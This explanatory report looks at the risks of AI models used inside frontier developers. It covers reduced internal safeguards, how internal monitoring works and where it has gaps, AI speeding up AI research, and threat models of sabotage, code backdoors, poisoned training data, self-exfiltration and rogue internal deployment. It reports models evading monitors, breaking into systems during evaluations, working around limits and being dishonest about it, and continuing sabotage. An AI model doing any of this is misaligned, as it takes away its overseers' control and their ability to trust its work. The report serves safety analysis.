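Competition gives companies a strong reason to keep delays short. A model that stays internal brings in no money from customers, and a rival may release an equally good one at any moment. In April, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a Mythos-level model, yet it released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, and it accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests in order to release the model sooner.

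The same pressure may not work next time. Mills reports that people inside both companies, and AI researchers more widely, are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the company and sell products built on them, such as tools for science or business. A company could then earn money from a model without giving anyone general access to it, which would remove much of the commercial reason for release.

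Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. As evidence, the spokesperson cited delays to the first stage of training for a recent model, which allowed time for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

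Delaying only a model's release widens the company's capability lead, because its staff keep access to the model and its researchers start on the next one, whereas delaying training narrows the lead, because the internal model stops improving while rivals' public models catch up. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore tentatively recommends against holding back a release unless the company also slows development and internal use. OpenAI has done some of both. Jackson notes that before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it had paused development of other models over similar concerns.

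## Which safeguards are weaker inside a developer and which are stronger

Premise 2 is that models used inside their developers have fewer restrictions and more access than the versions customers use. Apollo Research examined this question in April 2025 and called its account speculative, because so little was public about what companies did internally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much more. Some safeguards turn out to be weaker inside these companies than for the public, but others are stronger.

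The table compares seven layers of protection. The evidence on internal use comes mostly from those two companies, and other developers may do less.

| Layer | Public users | Inside developers | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Models refuse many harmful requests | Some researchers use helpful-only versions | How many people have these versions |
| Misuse filters | Classifiers screen requests in risky fields | Some models run without them, especially in security tests | Which filters cover ordinary staff use |
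| Testing before use | Long testing, with results published at release | Some review before staff use; training starts before anyone can test the result | How often a review has delayed internal use |
| Permissions | Customers decide what agents may do on their own systems | Agents do long tasks, sometimes with little human involvement | Which actions companies forbid |
| Code, compute and weights | No access to the developer's own | Wide access to code and compute, with extra controls on weights | How many changes to training code a human expert reviews |
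| Monitoring | Automated checks, mainly for misuse by customers | Automated checks, mainly for misbehaviour by models | How much a capable model could do unnoticed |
| Stopping a model | Withdrawal disrupts customers | Withdrawal disrupts only the company's own work | How readily a company would accept that cost |

### Why developers remove refusals and filters

To find out how much harm a model could do, a developer has to test it without refusals, which a helpful-only version makes possible. If the standard model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, it may lack the skills or may have refused to use them.

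Delaney and colleagues give examples from Claude Mythos Preview. During training, Anthropic had helpful-only snapshots of the model alongside the standard one. It used a helpful-only snapshot in a trial on virology protocols, comparing people who used it with people who used the older Opus 4.6 or no AI. It also used helpful-only versions to measure how well the model could evade safeguards and run influence operations.

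Helpful-only models are also useful for testing safeguards, because they will play roles that a model trained to refuse might not. Anthropic asked one to play a misaligned AI and gave its reasoning to a monitor that normally checks the work of internal agents. The monitor flagged 72% of the samples and missed the other 28%.

The known users of these versions are therefore researchers who run evaluations and participants in their trials. Outsiders do not know how many other employees have access to them. Apollo pointed out that if a company built its internal tools on a helpful-only model, everyone using those tools could gain abilities that the company withholds from the public, but it gave no example of a company doing so.

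Other models lack safeguards because they are unfinished. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, explains that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. OpenAI therefore relies on containment and has built offline environments for training and testing frontier models. When it used its strongest models to search the containment for weaknesses, they found some.

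Containment matters because tests with reduced or no safeguards have gone wrong. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations run without cyber safeguards. Because these models were being tested, the incidents show dangers of development more than of internal deployment.

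The everyday reasons to relax safeguards inside a developer are speed and money. Refusals and filters slow people down, especially security and biology researchers, whose legitimate requests resemble dangerous ones. Apollo expected companies to lean towards weaker safeguards internally because safeguards reduce capability. It also noted that content filters and reliability testing protect a company's reputation and make its products more useful to customers, so there is less commercial reason to provide them for staff. That argument works better for misuse filters than for reliability, because a company earns nothing by blocking its own researchers' requests but loses money directly when an agent deletes their work.

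Public filters are becoming stricter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that the company's model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that it needed stronger safeguards for release. Public filters also get far more testing than internal monitors. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes both a reward scheme in which hundreds of people looked for ways past the company's misuse safeguards and an automated system meant to match all of them combined. By contrast, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, though with inside access that the people in the reward scheme lacked.

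OpenAI's filters may now differ little between internal and external use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI applies similar controls to both, and quotes the company as saying it has strengthened internal security against misuse by people as well as misbehaviour by models. Anthropic's staff, however, use Mythos 5 rather than the more heavily filtered Fable 5.

### Access to code, compute and weights

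A model that behaves well in conversation can still be dangerous if it has the wrong permissions. Suppose a company gives a publicly released model write access to its training code and leaves every refusal and filter in place. One bad change by the model could damage its successor, and the refusals would not help because nobody has made a harmful request.

Apollo divides what an internal system may do into reading, writing and executing, and says the boundaries are imprecise. Reading includes using resources, such as computing power, as well as accessing information. A model that reviews a company's code may also be able to read its secret algorithms and learn how its security and oversight work. Writing means creating something new, such as training code for the next model. Executing means putting something into effect, such as by merging code, changing a dataset, starting other agents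 or directing robots or people.

Letting an agent merge changes to the training code, as well as write them, removes a human check. If the agent can only propose changes, a flawed one has no effect until an engineer approves it. Apollo described human review as the best practice in 2025, but warned that AI systems might come to write code faster than people could review it. An engineer who approves everything without reading it is effectively letting the agent merge its own changes.

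Apollo also warned that an internal system might hold all three permissions over its own weights, training or oversight, or over those of its successors. At the time, no public evidence showed what permissions companies granted. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, sometimes without frequent human interaction. Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions in its risk assessment, and that access limits alone could not rule out any of the routes to harm.

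Some limits remained. Mythos Preview could use computing resources but had no permission to manage access controls. Anthropic used AI to help review code changes, and employees needed a colleague's approval to access the weights.

Customers also give agents write and execute permissions, and an agent that controls a customer's servers can ruin that customer's business. But it cannot alter the model that other customers use, whereas an internal agent with access to training code might. This is the clearest difference between customer and internal use, and it would remain even if both used the same model and it refused the same requests.

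The danger also depends on who may use a system. Apollo considers access for the whole company, for selected teams or for a few leaders. Limiting access to a smaller group reduces the chances for misuse but leaves fewer people to notice it. An employee who can rewrite a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, could tell the model to serve the employee's own interests. Staff may also train their own variants of a model, which can be hard for the company to track. Some internal systems may be used only by other AI systems.

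Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which uses they prohibit, such as letting a model put code into production by itself or modify its own weights, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell how often internal agents have permission to execute actions in practice.

### Testing before internal use

Customers get a model after its developer has tested it and published the results. Apollo suspected that companies tested internal systems less and discovered faults in them through use. Practices have since improved somewhat. Anthropic now reviews models before internal deployment, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal use. But OpenAI published the card only in mid-November, after its staff had begun using the models, which was too late to warn outsiders about that earlier use.

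Training is harder to safeguard because nobody can test a model before it exists. Anthropic instead checked the tasks Mythos Preview would train on for any that rewarded cheating or seeking power. It found nothing concerning related to power-seeking and fixed many other faults, but it missed some bad tasks and trained the model on them.

### What the companies monitor

OpenAI's internal monitoring grew considerably during 2026. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the March system, which reviewed sessions after they ended. It read the agents' actions and reasoning and passed suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, a figure that doesn't include other kinds of use. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, tested the monitoring as it stood on 21 July and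 found gaps.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of monitoring in place by late October. Activation probes first look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations. A model then reviews the agent's work, followed by an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI now aims to intervene before an incident gets worse. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

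In April 2026, Anthropic used an older model, Opus 4.6, to check most internal agent work after the fact. One of its monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic it saw, and a second stage filtered out 95% of those flags. Researchers then read around 50 agent runs a week. At those rates, a million exchanges would produce about 10,000 flags, about 500 of which would remain after the second stage.

The filter can discard real problems. When Anthropic added records of five staged attacks to a day's traffic, the filter discarded one of them. The monitor also flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, but the system failed to bring them to researchers' attention.

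This system did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Anthropic had separate monitors for training, and it logged all reinforcement learning and most evaluations so that staff could investigate later. The METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of testing, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic has patched some of them. The company thought its monitoring would probably reveal egregious misconduct by internal agents, but not deliberate underperformance. It also admitted that its protections depended significantly on models lacking information about the weak points.

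Monitoring of public deployments mainly targets misuse by customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since June, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

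Anthropic's April assessment of internal use left out deliberate misuse, so it offers little evidence about how quickly the company would notice an employee planning a crime with a helpful-only model. Delaney and colleagues treat the lack of reporting on insider threats as a safety gap. They recommend giving the details to regulators in confidence, because a public account could help a malicious insider. Companies may therefore have good controls that they have not disclosed, but outsiders cannot check.

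### What is easier to do with internal use

A developer can observe its own use of a model more completely than its customers' use. It owns the work, so it can log everything and read the logs without breaching a customer's privacy. It can also read the model's full reasoning and probe its internal calculations, which would expose some plans before the model acts on them.

Reading a model's reasoning may be becoming less useful. OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz writes that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But he expects that monitoring the reasoning will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, if it still has any now.

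A developer can also withdraw an internal model within hours without harming any customers. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June, every customer lost access, but stopping internal use delays only the company's own work. An OpenAI employee said the company took down a popular internal system for further testing even though this slowed its work.

The more a company relies on its agents, the more disruptive it is to stop them. At Anthropic, where agents already work far more hours than employees do, a complete stop would halt a large part of the company's work. Stopping a model also doesn't undo the changes it has already made, and it helps only if someone has noticed the problem.

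### How far "least safeguarded" is true

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic compared the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in internal and external use. It rated such harm from internal use as "likely to be mitigated". It considered such harm from external use less likely to arise, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic apparently thinks its defences against misaligned models are stronger inside the company, where it also sees the greater danger.

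That is a company's judgement of its own defences. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument, but they worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight.

"Least safeguarded" accurately describes helpful-only models and unfinished ones, many of which are being tested, not deployed. It may also be accurate for protection against misuse by employees, but little about that is public. It probably no longer describes the standard models that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI use for their work, because the companies seem to watch those for misalignment at least as closely as they watch customers' agents.

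Premise 2 therefore depends mainly on access, which can outweigh better monitoring. Suppose that monitors catch and reverse 19 out of 20 harmful acts by internal agents but none by customers' agents. If access to training systems made each internal act 100 times as damaging, the average harmful act by an internal agent would still do five times as much harm as one by a customer's agent.

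## Using models to speed up AI research

According to premise 3, faults and advantages both compound when models help build their successors. There is far more evidence about the advantages, though outsiders may notice a speed-up only when the company releases a stronger model, which it may never do.

### What models do in the research cycle

AI research follows a cycle of roughly six steps. Researchers think of a way to improve a model, write the code to try it, run an experiment and analyse the results. If the idea works, it goes into a full training run, which also needs training data and some way of grading the model's answers. Developers use models in every step, with very uneven results.

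Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model judged the successes.

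Models are also very good at running experiments once somebody has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

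METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) reports that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, but are significantly weaker at strategic judgement.

Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

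Models did worse with less guidance. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

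Analysis seems to lie somewhere in between. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had made a poor choice in an investigation, and asked various models what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the company's best model the previous November. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these figures show that models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

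Less is public about training data and grading. Charnock and colleagues want developers to say whether internal models generate training data. They also cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. At Anthropic, Claude reviews every proposed change to the codebase. The company estimates that this kind of review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

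This unevenness likely exists because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was good.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is much lower than Claude's share of the code, presumably because leading a piece of work involves more than writing the code for it.

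### Three measures of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI increases what a person or company gets done. Someone who achieves twice as much with AI as without it has an uplift of 2. People often support claims about uplift with three different measures: the share of code that AI writes, the time it saves on tasks, and the pace of a company's overall progress.

The share of code written by models is the easiest measure to calculate and the least informative. If a model writes 80% of a company's code but the company produces no more code than before, its research may be no faster. But Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

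Time saved is a more relevant measure, but most of the figures are self-reported. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Overall progress had sped up much less than code or output. In April, Anthropic judged that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. It reported 8 times the code and 4 times the output within a few months of that judgment, and all three estimates could be roughly right.

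One reason for the differences is that people change what they do when AI speeds up some tasks. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour. AI then doubles the engineer's speed at code changes only. The same work now takes six hours, an uplift of 33%. But if the engineer keeps splitting the day evenly, they finish four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. Under METR's assumptions, the increase in the value of the work lies between these two figures.

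The range between measures of uplift widens quickly as AI improves. In METR's example, if AI makes code changes five times faster, the uplift is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, while the value of the work rises by 124%. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it much faster. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. Anthropic lists these fixes among work that would not otherwise have happened, so although they were useful, they were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

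### How slow steps limit the total

Some steps in research remain slow however fast the others become. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

A ten-week project might involve six weeks of coding and analysis and four weeks of waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI does the first part ten times faster, those six weeks shrink to 0.6, and the project takes 4.6 weeks, about 2.2 times faster overall. If AI could speed up nine of the ten weeks by the same factor, the project would take 1.9 weeks, about 5.3 times faster.

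| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 50 |

At 60%, making the model ten times faster again hardly helps, because the other four weeks remain. Extending AI's help to more of the work would help far more. If models also cut the experiments and decisions in the ten-week project from four weeks to two, the speed-up would rise from 2.2 to about 3.8. Anthropic's test with the small training program suggests that models can sometimes make experiments run faster, though a small program may be much easier to improve than one that the company's engineers have already tuned for a frontier model.

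The formula assumes people keep doing the same mix of work, so it gives METR's uplift on old tasks. With *f* at 50%, it reproduces both of METR's figures, 33% and 67%. It understates the gain if people can usefully shift their effort towards what AI does well.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's code figures to estimate how much models speed up AI research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Even instant coding could then only double their output of code, because they would have to spend all the time they saved on the other work. They actually produced eight times as much code, so either the extra code has some value by itself or they were wasting a great deal of effort.

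If researchers spend their time sensibly and the new code is as good as the old, Kwa's standard model gives an uplift per researcher of √8, or about 2.8. Changing the assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work barely affects that figure. The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code, and to about 2 if AI also takes nearly twice as many lines to do the same job. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

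Faster researchers still share a limited amount of computing power. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.8 per researcher makes research only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. The 1.8 figure is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not yet doubled the company's progress.

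### From a measured slowdown to a measured speed-up

In the best-known experiment on AI and productivity, run in early 2025, METR randomly assigned tasks from open-source software projects to be done with or without AI. The 16 experienced developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The 40-point gap between belief and measurement still matters because much of the later evidence is self-reported.

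METR ran another trial in late 2025, but such trials have become hard to run. Kwa writes that developers' preference for working with AI eventually ruled out a randomised trial of its effect. Between February and April 2026, METR instead surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them outside AI companies, about how AI had changed their work (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question.

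Even those lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

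In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had relied on a smaller survey of its own staff to argue that the danger from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but largely because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it fully.

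METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. The team also interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

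The public evidence for this comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, a 1.9-fold increase in the rate of progress (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

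It is even less certain how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR guessed about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but research also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. Under the rule of thumb above, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of research, but doubling labour alone raises it by only about 46%. After accounting for the role of compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below half.

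If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for less than half, the figure is below 1.5. The two sides could be answering different questions if only one of them credits AI with the extra computing power a company buys to keep up with its AI-assisted researchers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same assessment. If larger training runs and better methods each used to contribute half of AI progress, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Computing power for experiments also limits how fast methods improve, so Cotra estimates that researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast, and perhaps 10 times by now because the easiest ideas have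 already been found. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 times. The agreement is suggestive, but people have badly misjudged their own uplift before.

METR's November report on public models is better evidence about which work AI can take over than about how much faster research has become. METR had earlier found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which Anthropic notes was near the limit of what the existing tasks could measure. Newsroom America reports that METR then added tasks that would take people far longer, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. In the bottleneck formula, these results suggest a large *s* for well-specified work, but the poor results on judgement suggest that *f* is still well below 100%.

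The evidence as a whole makes it likely that AI is substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, though perhaps by less than a factor of two. There is much less evidence about other companies. Whether faster research produces models that speed up research further is a separate and much more speculative question.

### Why outsiders may not see the speed-up

Better training methods are far easier to hide than a bigger data centre. Researchers call some of these methods compute multipliers, because they give a developer the same ability from less computing power. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model helps training about as much as a second data centre of the same size. A data centre needs land, electricity and thousands of chips, all of which leave records, while the method may be a few pages of code. Better training data is similarly easy to conceal, and neither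 improvement requires a new product.

Anthropic's acceleration was hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors), points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress, with Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. Mowshowitz considers that explanation untenable once the internal models are included.

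Companies' public statements can leave out a good deal. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's published assessment, explaining that it could help other developers speed up.

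Still, if Tadepalli is right, faster researchers need more computing power, and large purchases are hard to conceal. But purchases don't show how a company divides its chips between customers and research. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies disclose what share of the computing power they use to run models internally goes to internal models. They also note that shifts of computing power or staff towards internal use can signal automation. Hiring is harder to interpret, because a company might hire fewer researchers if AI replaces them or more if AI makes each of them more productive.

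Published research is less informative than it could be because companies have the most reason to keep secret the methods that give them the greatest advantage. Companies do volunteer some information. Anthropic, for example, released its own figures on code and staff output, and told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

A company's next release is probably the best evidence of whether AI is speeding up its research, because anyone can test the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, detected an acceleration in three public measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. But outsiders get this evidence late, and the faster the research, the more progress they miss during the same delay. If the company never releases the model, outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence.

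## How a misaligned model could do lasting harm from inside

The other half of premise 3, that faults compound when models help build their successors, rests more on argument than on measurement. The argument has five steps: a model has an aim or habit its developer did not want, tests miss it, the developer gives the model research work, that work affects the model's successors or the safety research on them, and the effect lasts.

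### The five steps and the objections to them

Models have unwanted habits, but scattered faults may never add up to lasting harm. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme divided frontier models' errors into systematic and incoherent components. The incoherent component increasingly dominated as tasks got harder and the models reasoned for longer. That is evidence against a model having a secret plan, but weaker evidence against it having a small bias. If a model grades 10,000 safety experiments, erratic errors may average out, but slight generosity in every grade will skew the average however many experiments it grades.

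Tests would then have to miss the fault. A misaligned model in heavy use would have thousands of chances to give itself away, and current models are poor at keeping secrets. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length in writing, while earlier models almost never succeeded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. However, every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from real use. Anthropic's audit also missed a model that researchers had trained to put flaws into code only after repeated use with the same memory file, though the company's monitoring did detect the behaviour.

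Developers already give models research work, but people still check much of it. In April, Anthropic relied on the premise that Claude handled no critical part of its research workflow without human review or other checks, though it expected this to change as models became more reliable. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz inferred from the company's August report that people no longer do most internal code reviews.

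Simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues illustrate how a model's work could affect later systems. In them, AI agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to shape later outcomes. These were staged, high-stakes situations, and the UK AISI result suggests that current models rarely do such things unprompted. However, they may continue sabotage that is already under way. When an outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a research project that already contained small acts of sabotage, the model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue them.

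A model may mislead safety research even without an unwanted aim. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that agents with no intention of sabotage could still produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, because much of the research is hard to supervise. A developer that trusted the assessment could then deploy a misaligned model by mistake.

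The last step is the least certain because each successor goes through its own training and tests. Developers keep improving both, so a fault introduced today would have to survive checks that do not exist yet. But models increasingly help to build those checks, and a fault that a model introduces into a check can remain after the model itself is no longer used.

### Three kinds of misalignment

Anthropic calls misalignment coherent when a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent is behind most of what a model does, even if the model usually behaves well. A model with such a hidden aim could wait for the best opportunities or take many small steps that add up. It has much better opportunities inside a developer than with a customer, because the developer may have it work on its successor or on the systems that monitor it. But coherent misalignment is also the kind that tests are most likely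 to find, because it is active in so many situations.

Misbehaviour in the service of an assigned task needs no hidden aim. Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and common-sense limits to get past a technical obstacle. In fewer than 2 out of every million outputs, it was also dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on experience with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes extremely misleading output as quite common on very hard tasks, but reports no clear and obviously intentional lies. (Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned.)

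This kind of misbehaviour probably does more total harm among customers, because they give models far more tasks. But inside a developer, a single workaround could permanently weaken the company's security or leave an agent running unmonitored. Anthropic considered such side effects possible but unlikely.

Misalignment can also appear during use, in a model that behaved well when its developer tested it. Anthropic calls misalignment context-dependent if only certain situations bring it out. It considers this less severe than the coherent kind, because the triggering situations may not be those where the model could do the most damage. Mowshowitz objects that the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain.

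Misalignment may spread more easily inside a developer than among its customers. Agents inside a developer often work on the same code and read each other's messages, so a fault could pass between them and reach a model in training. Customers' agents are more separate, although the public internet connects them and nobody monitors all of it. People inside a developer are also more likely to notice the problem. Anthropic thinks that if a large piece of harmful information reached hundreds of internal copies over a few days, an employee or researcher would probably come across it.

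### Six ways to do harm

Anthropic's April update examines six pathways to harm. None is a catastrophe in itself, but each could make a later catastrophe more likely. For each pathway, Anthropic lists reasons for reassurance and rates their strength.

| Pathway | What it would harm | Moderate reassurance | Weak reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse underperformance on safety research | The speed and general quality of the research | No sign of the motive; staff check the work | Monitoring; training that rewards good work |
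| Targeted undermining of safety research | A few important conclusions | No sign of the motive; monitoring | Staff check the work |
| Code backdoors | The company's security against later models | No sign of the motive; monitoring; ordinary security | None listed |
| Poisoned training data | The aims of later models | No sign of the motive | Data review; better checks in future |
| Self-exfiltration | The company's control over a model | No sign of the motive; limited damage after escape | Monitoring; security on weights |
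| Persistent rogue internal deployment | The company's control of its own computers | No sign of a harmful use for it | No sign of the motive; monitoring; checks on computer use |

Anthropic lists 21 reasons and rates none of them above moderate. Its confidence therefore comes from combining several imperfect reasons, which is reasonable only if no single cause would make them all fail.

Diffuse underperformance could leave a company without a safeguard when it needs one, even if no single result is badly wrong. For a project that is at least one employee's main priority, Anthropic expected selective underperformance to make an experiment or safeguard take at most about four times as long to implement correctly. If work on more capable models continued at full speed, a delay of that size could leave safety research far behind.

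Targeted undermining would do its damage by leading a company to make a bad decision. For example, a company that wrongly concluded that a safeguard worked might give the next model more freedom. Anthropic thinks it could reverse most of this harm if it found the tampering reasonably quickly.

Anthropic is concerned that one model might leave backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses in a computer system, that a later, more capable model could find and use. Poisoned training data could instead change what the later model pursues, or make an automated monitor overlook certain behaviour. Anthropic considers its current review of training data weak reassurance, partly because its automatic filters do not cover all the data.

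A model self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights or another model's out of the company, and criminals might then steal the copy from a less secure computer. Anthropic still expected limited damage if Mythos Preview did this, because running itself unnoticed for long would be near or beyond the limit of its abilities. Mowshowitz rejects a similar argument in the August report. He sees no reason to assume that a stronger model's escape would not be quite bad.

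A persistent rogue internal deployment could make the other five harms easier. Anthropic finds it somewhat plausible that a model would start one merely to get around a limit on its permissions, so the absence of a hidden aim is only weak reassurance here.

### Why Anthropic judged the risk very low, but higher than before

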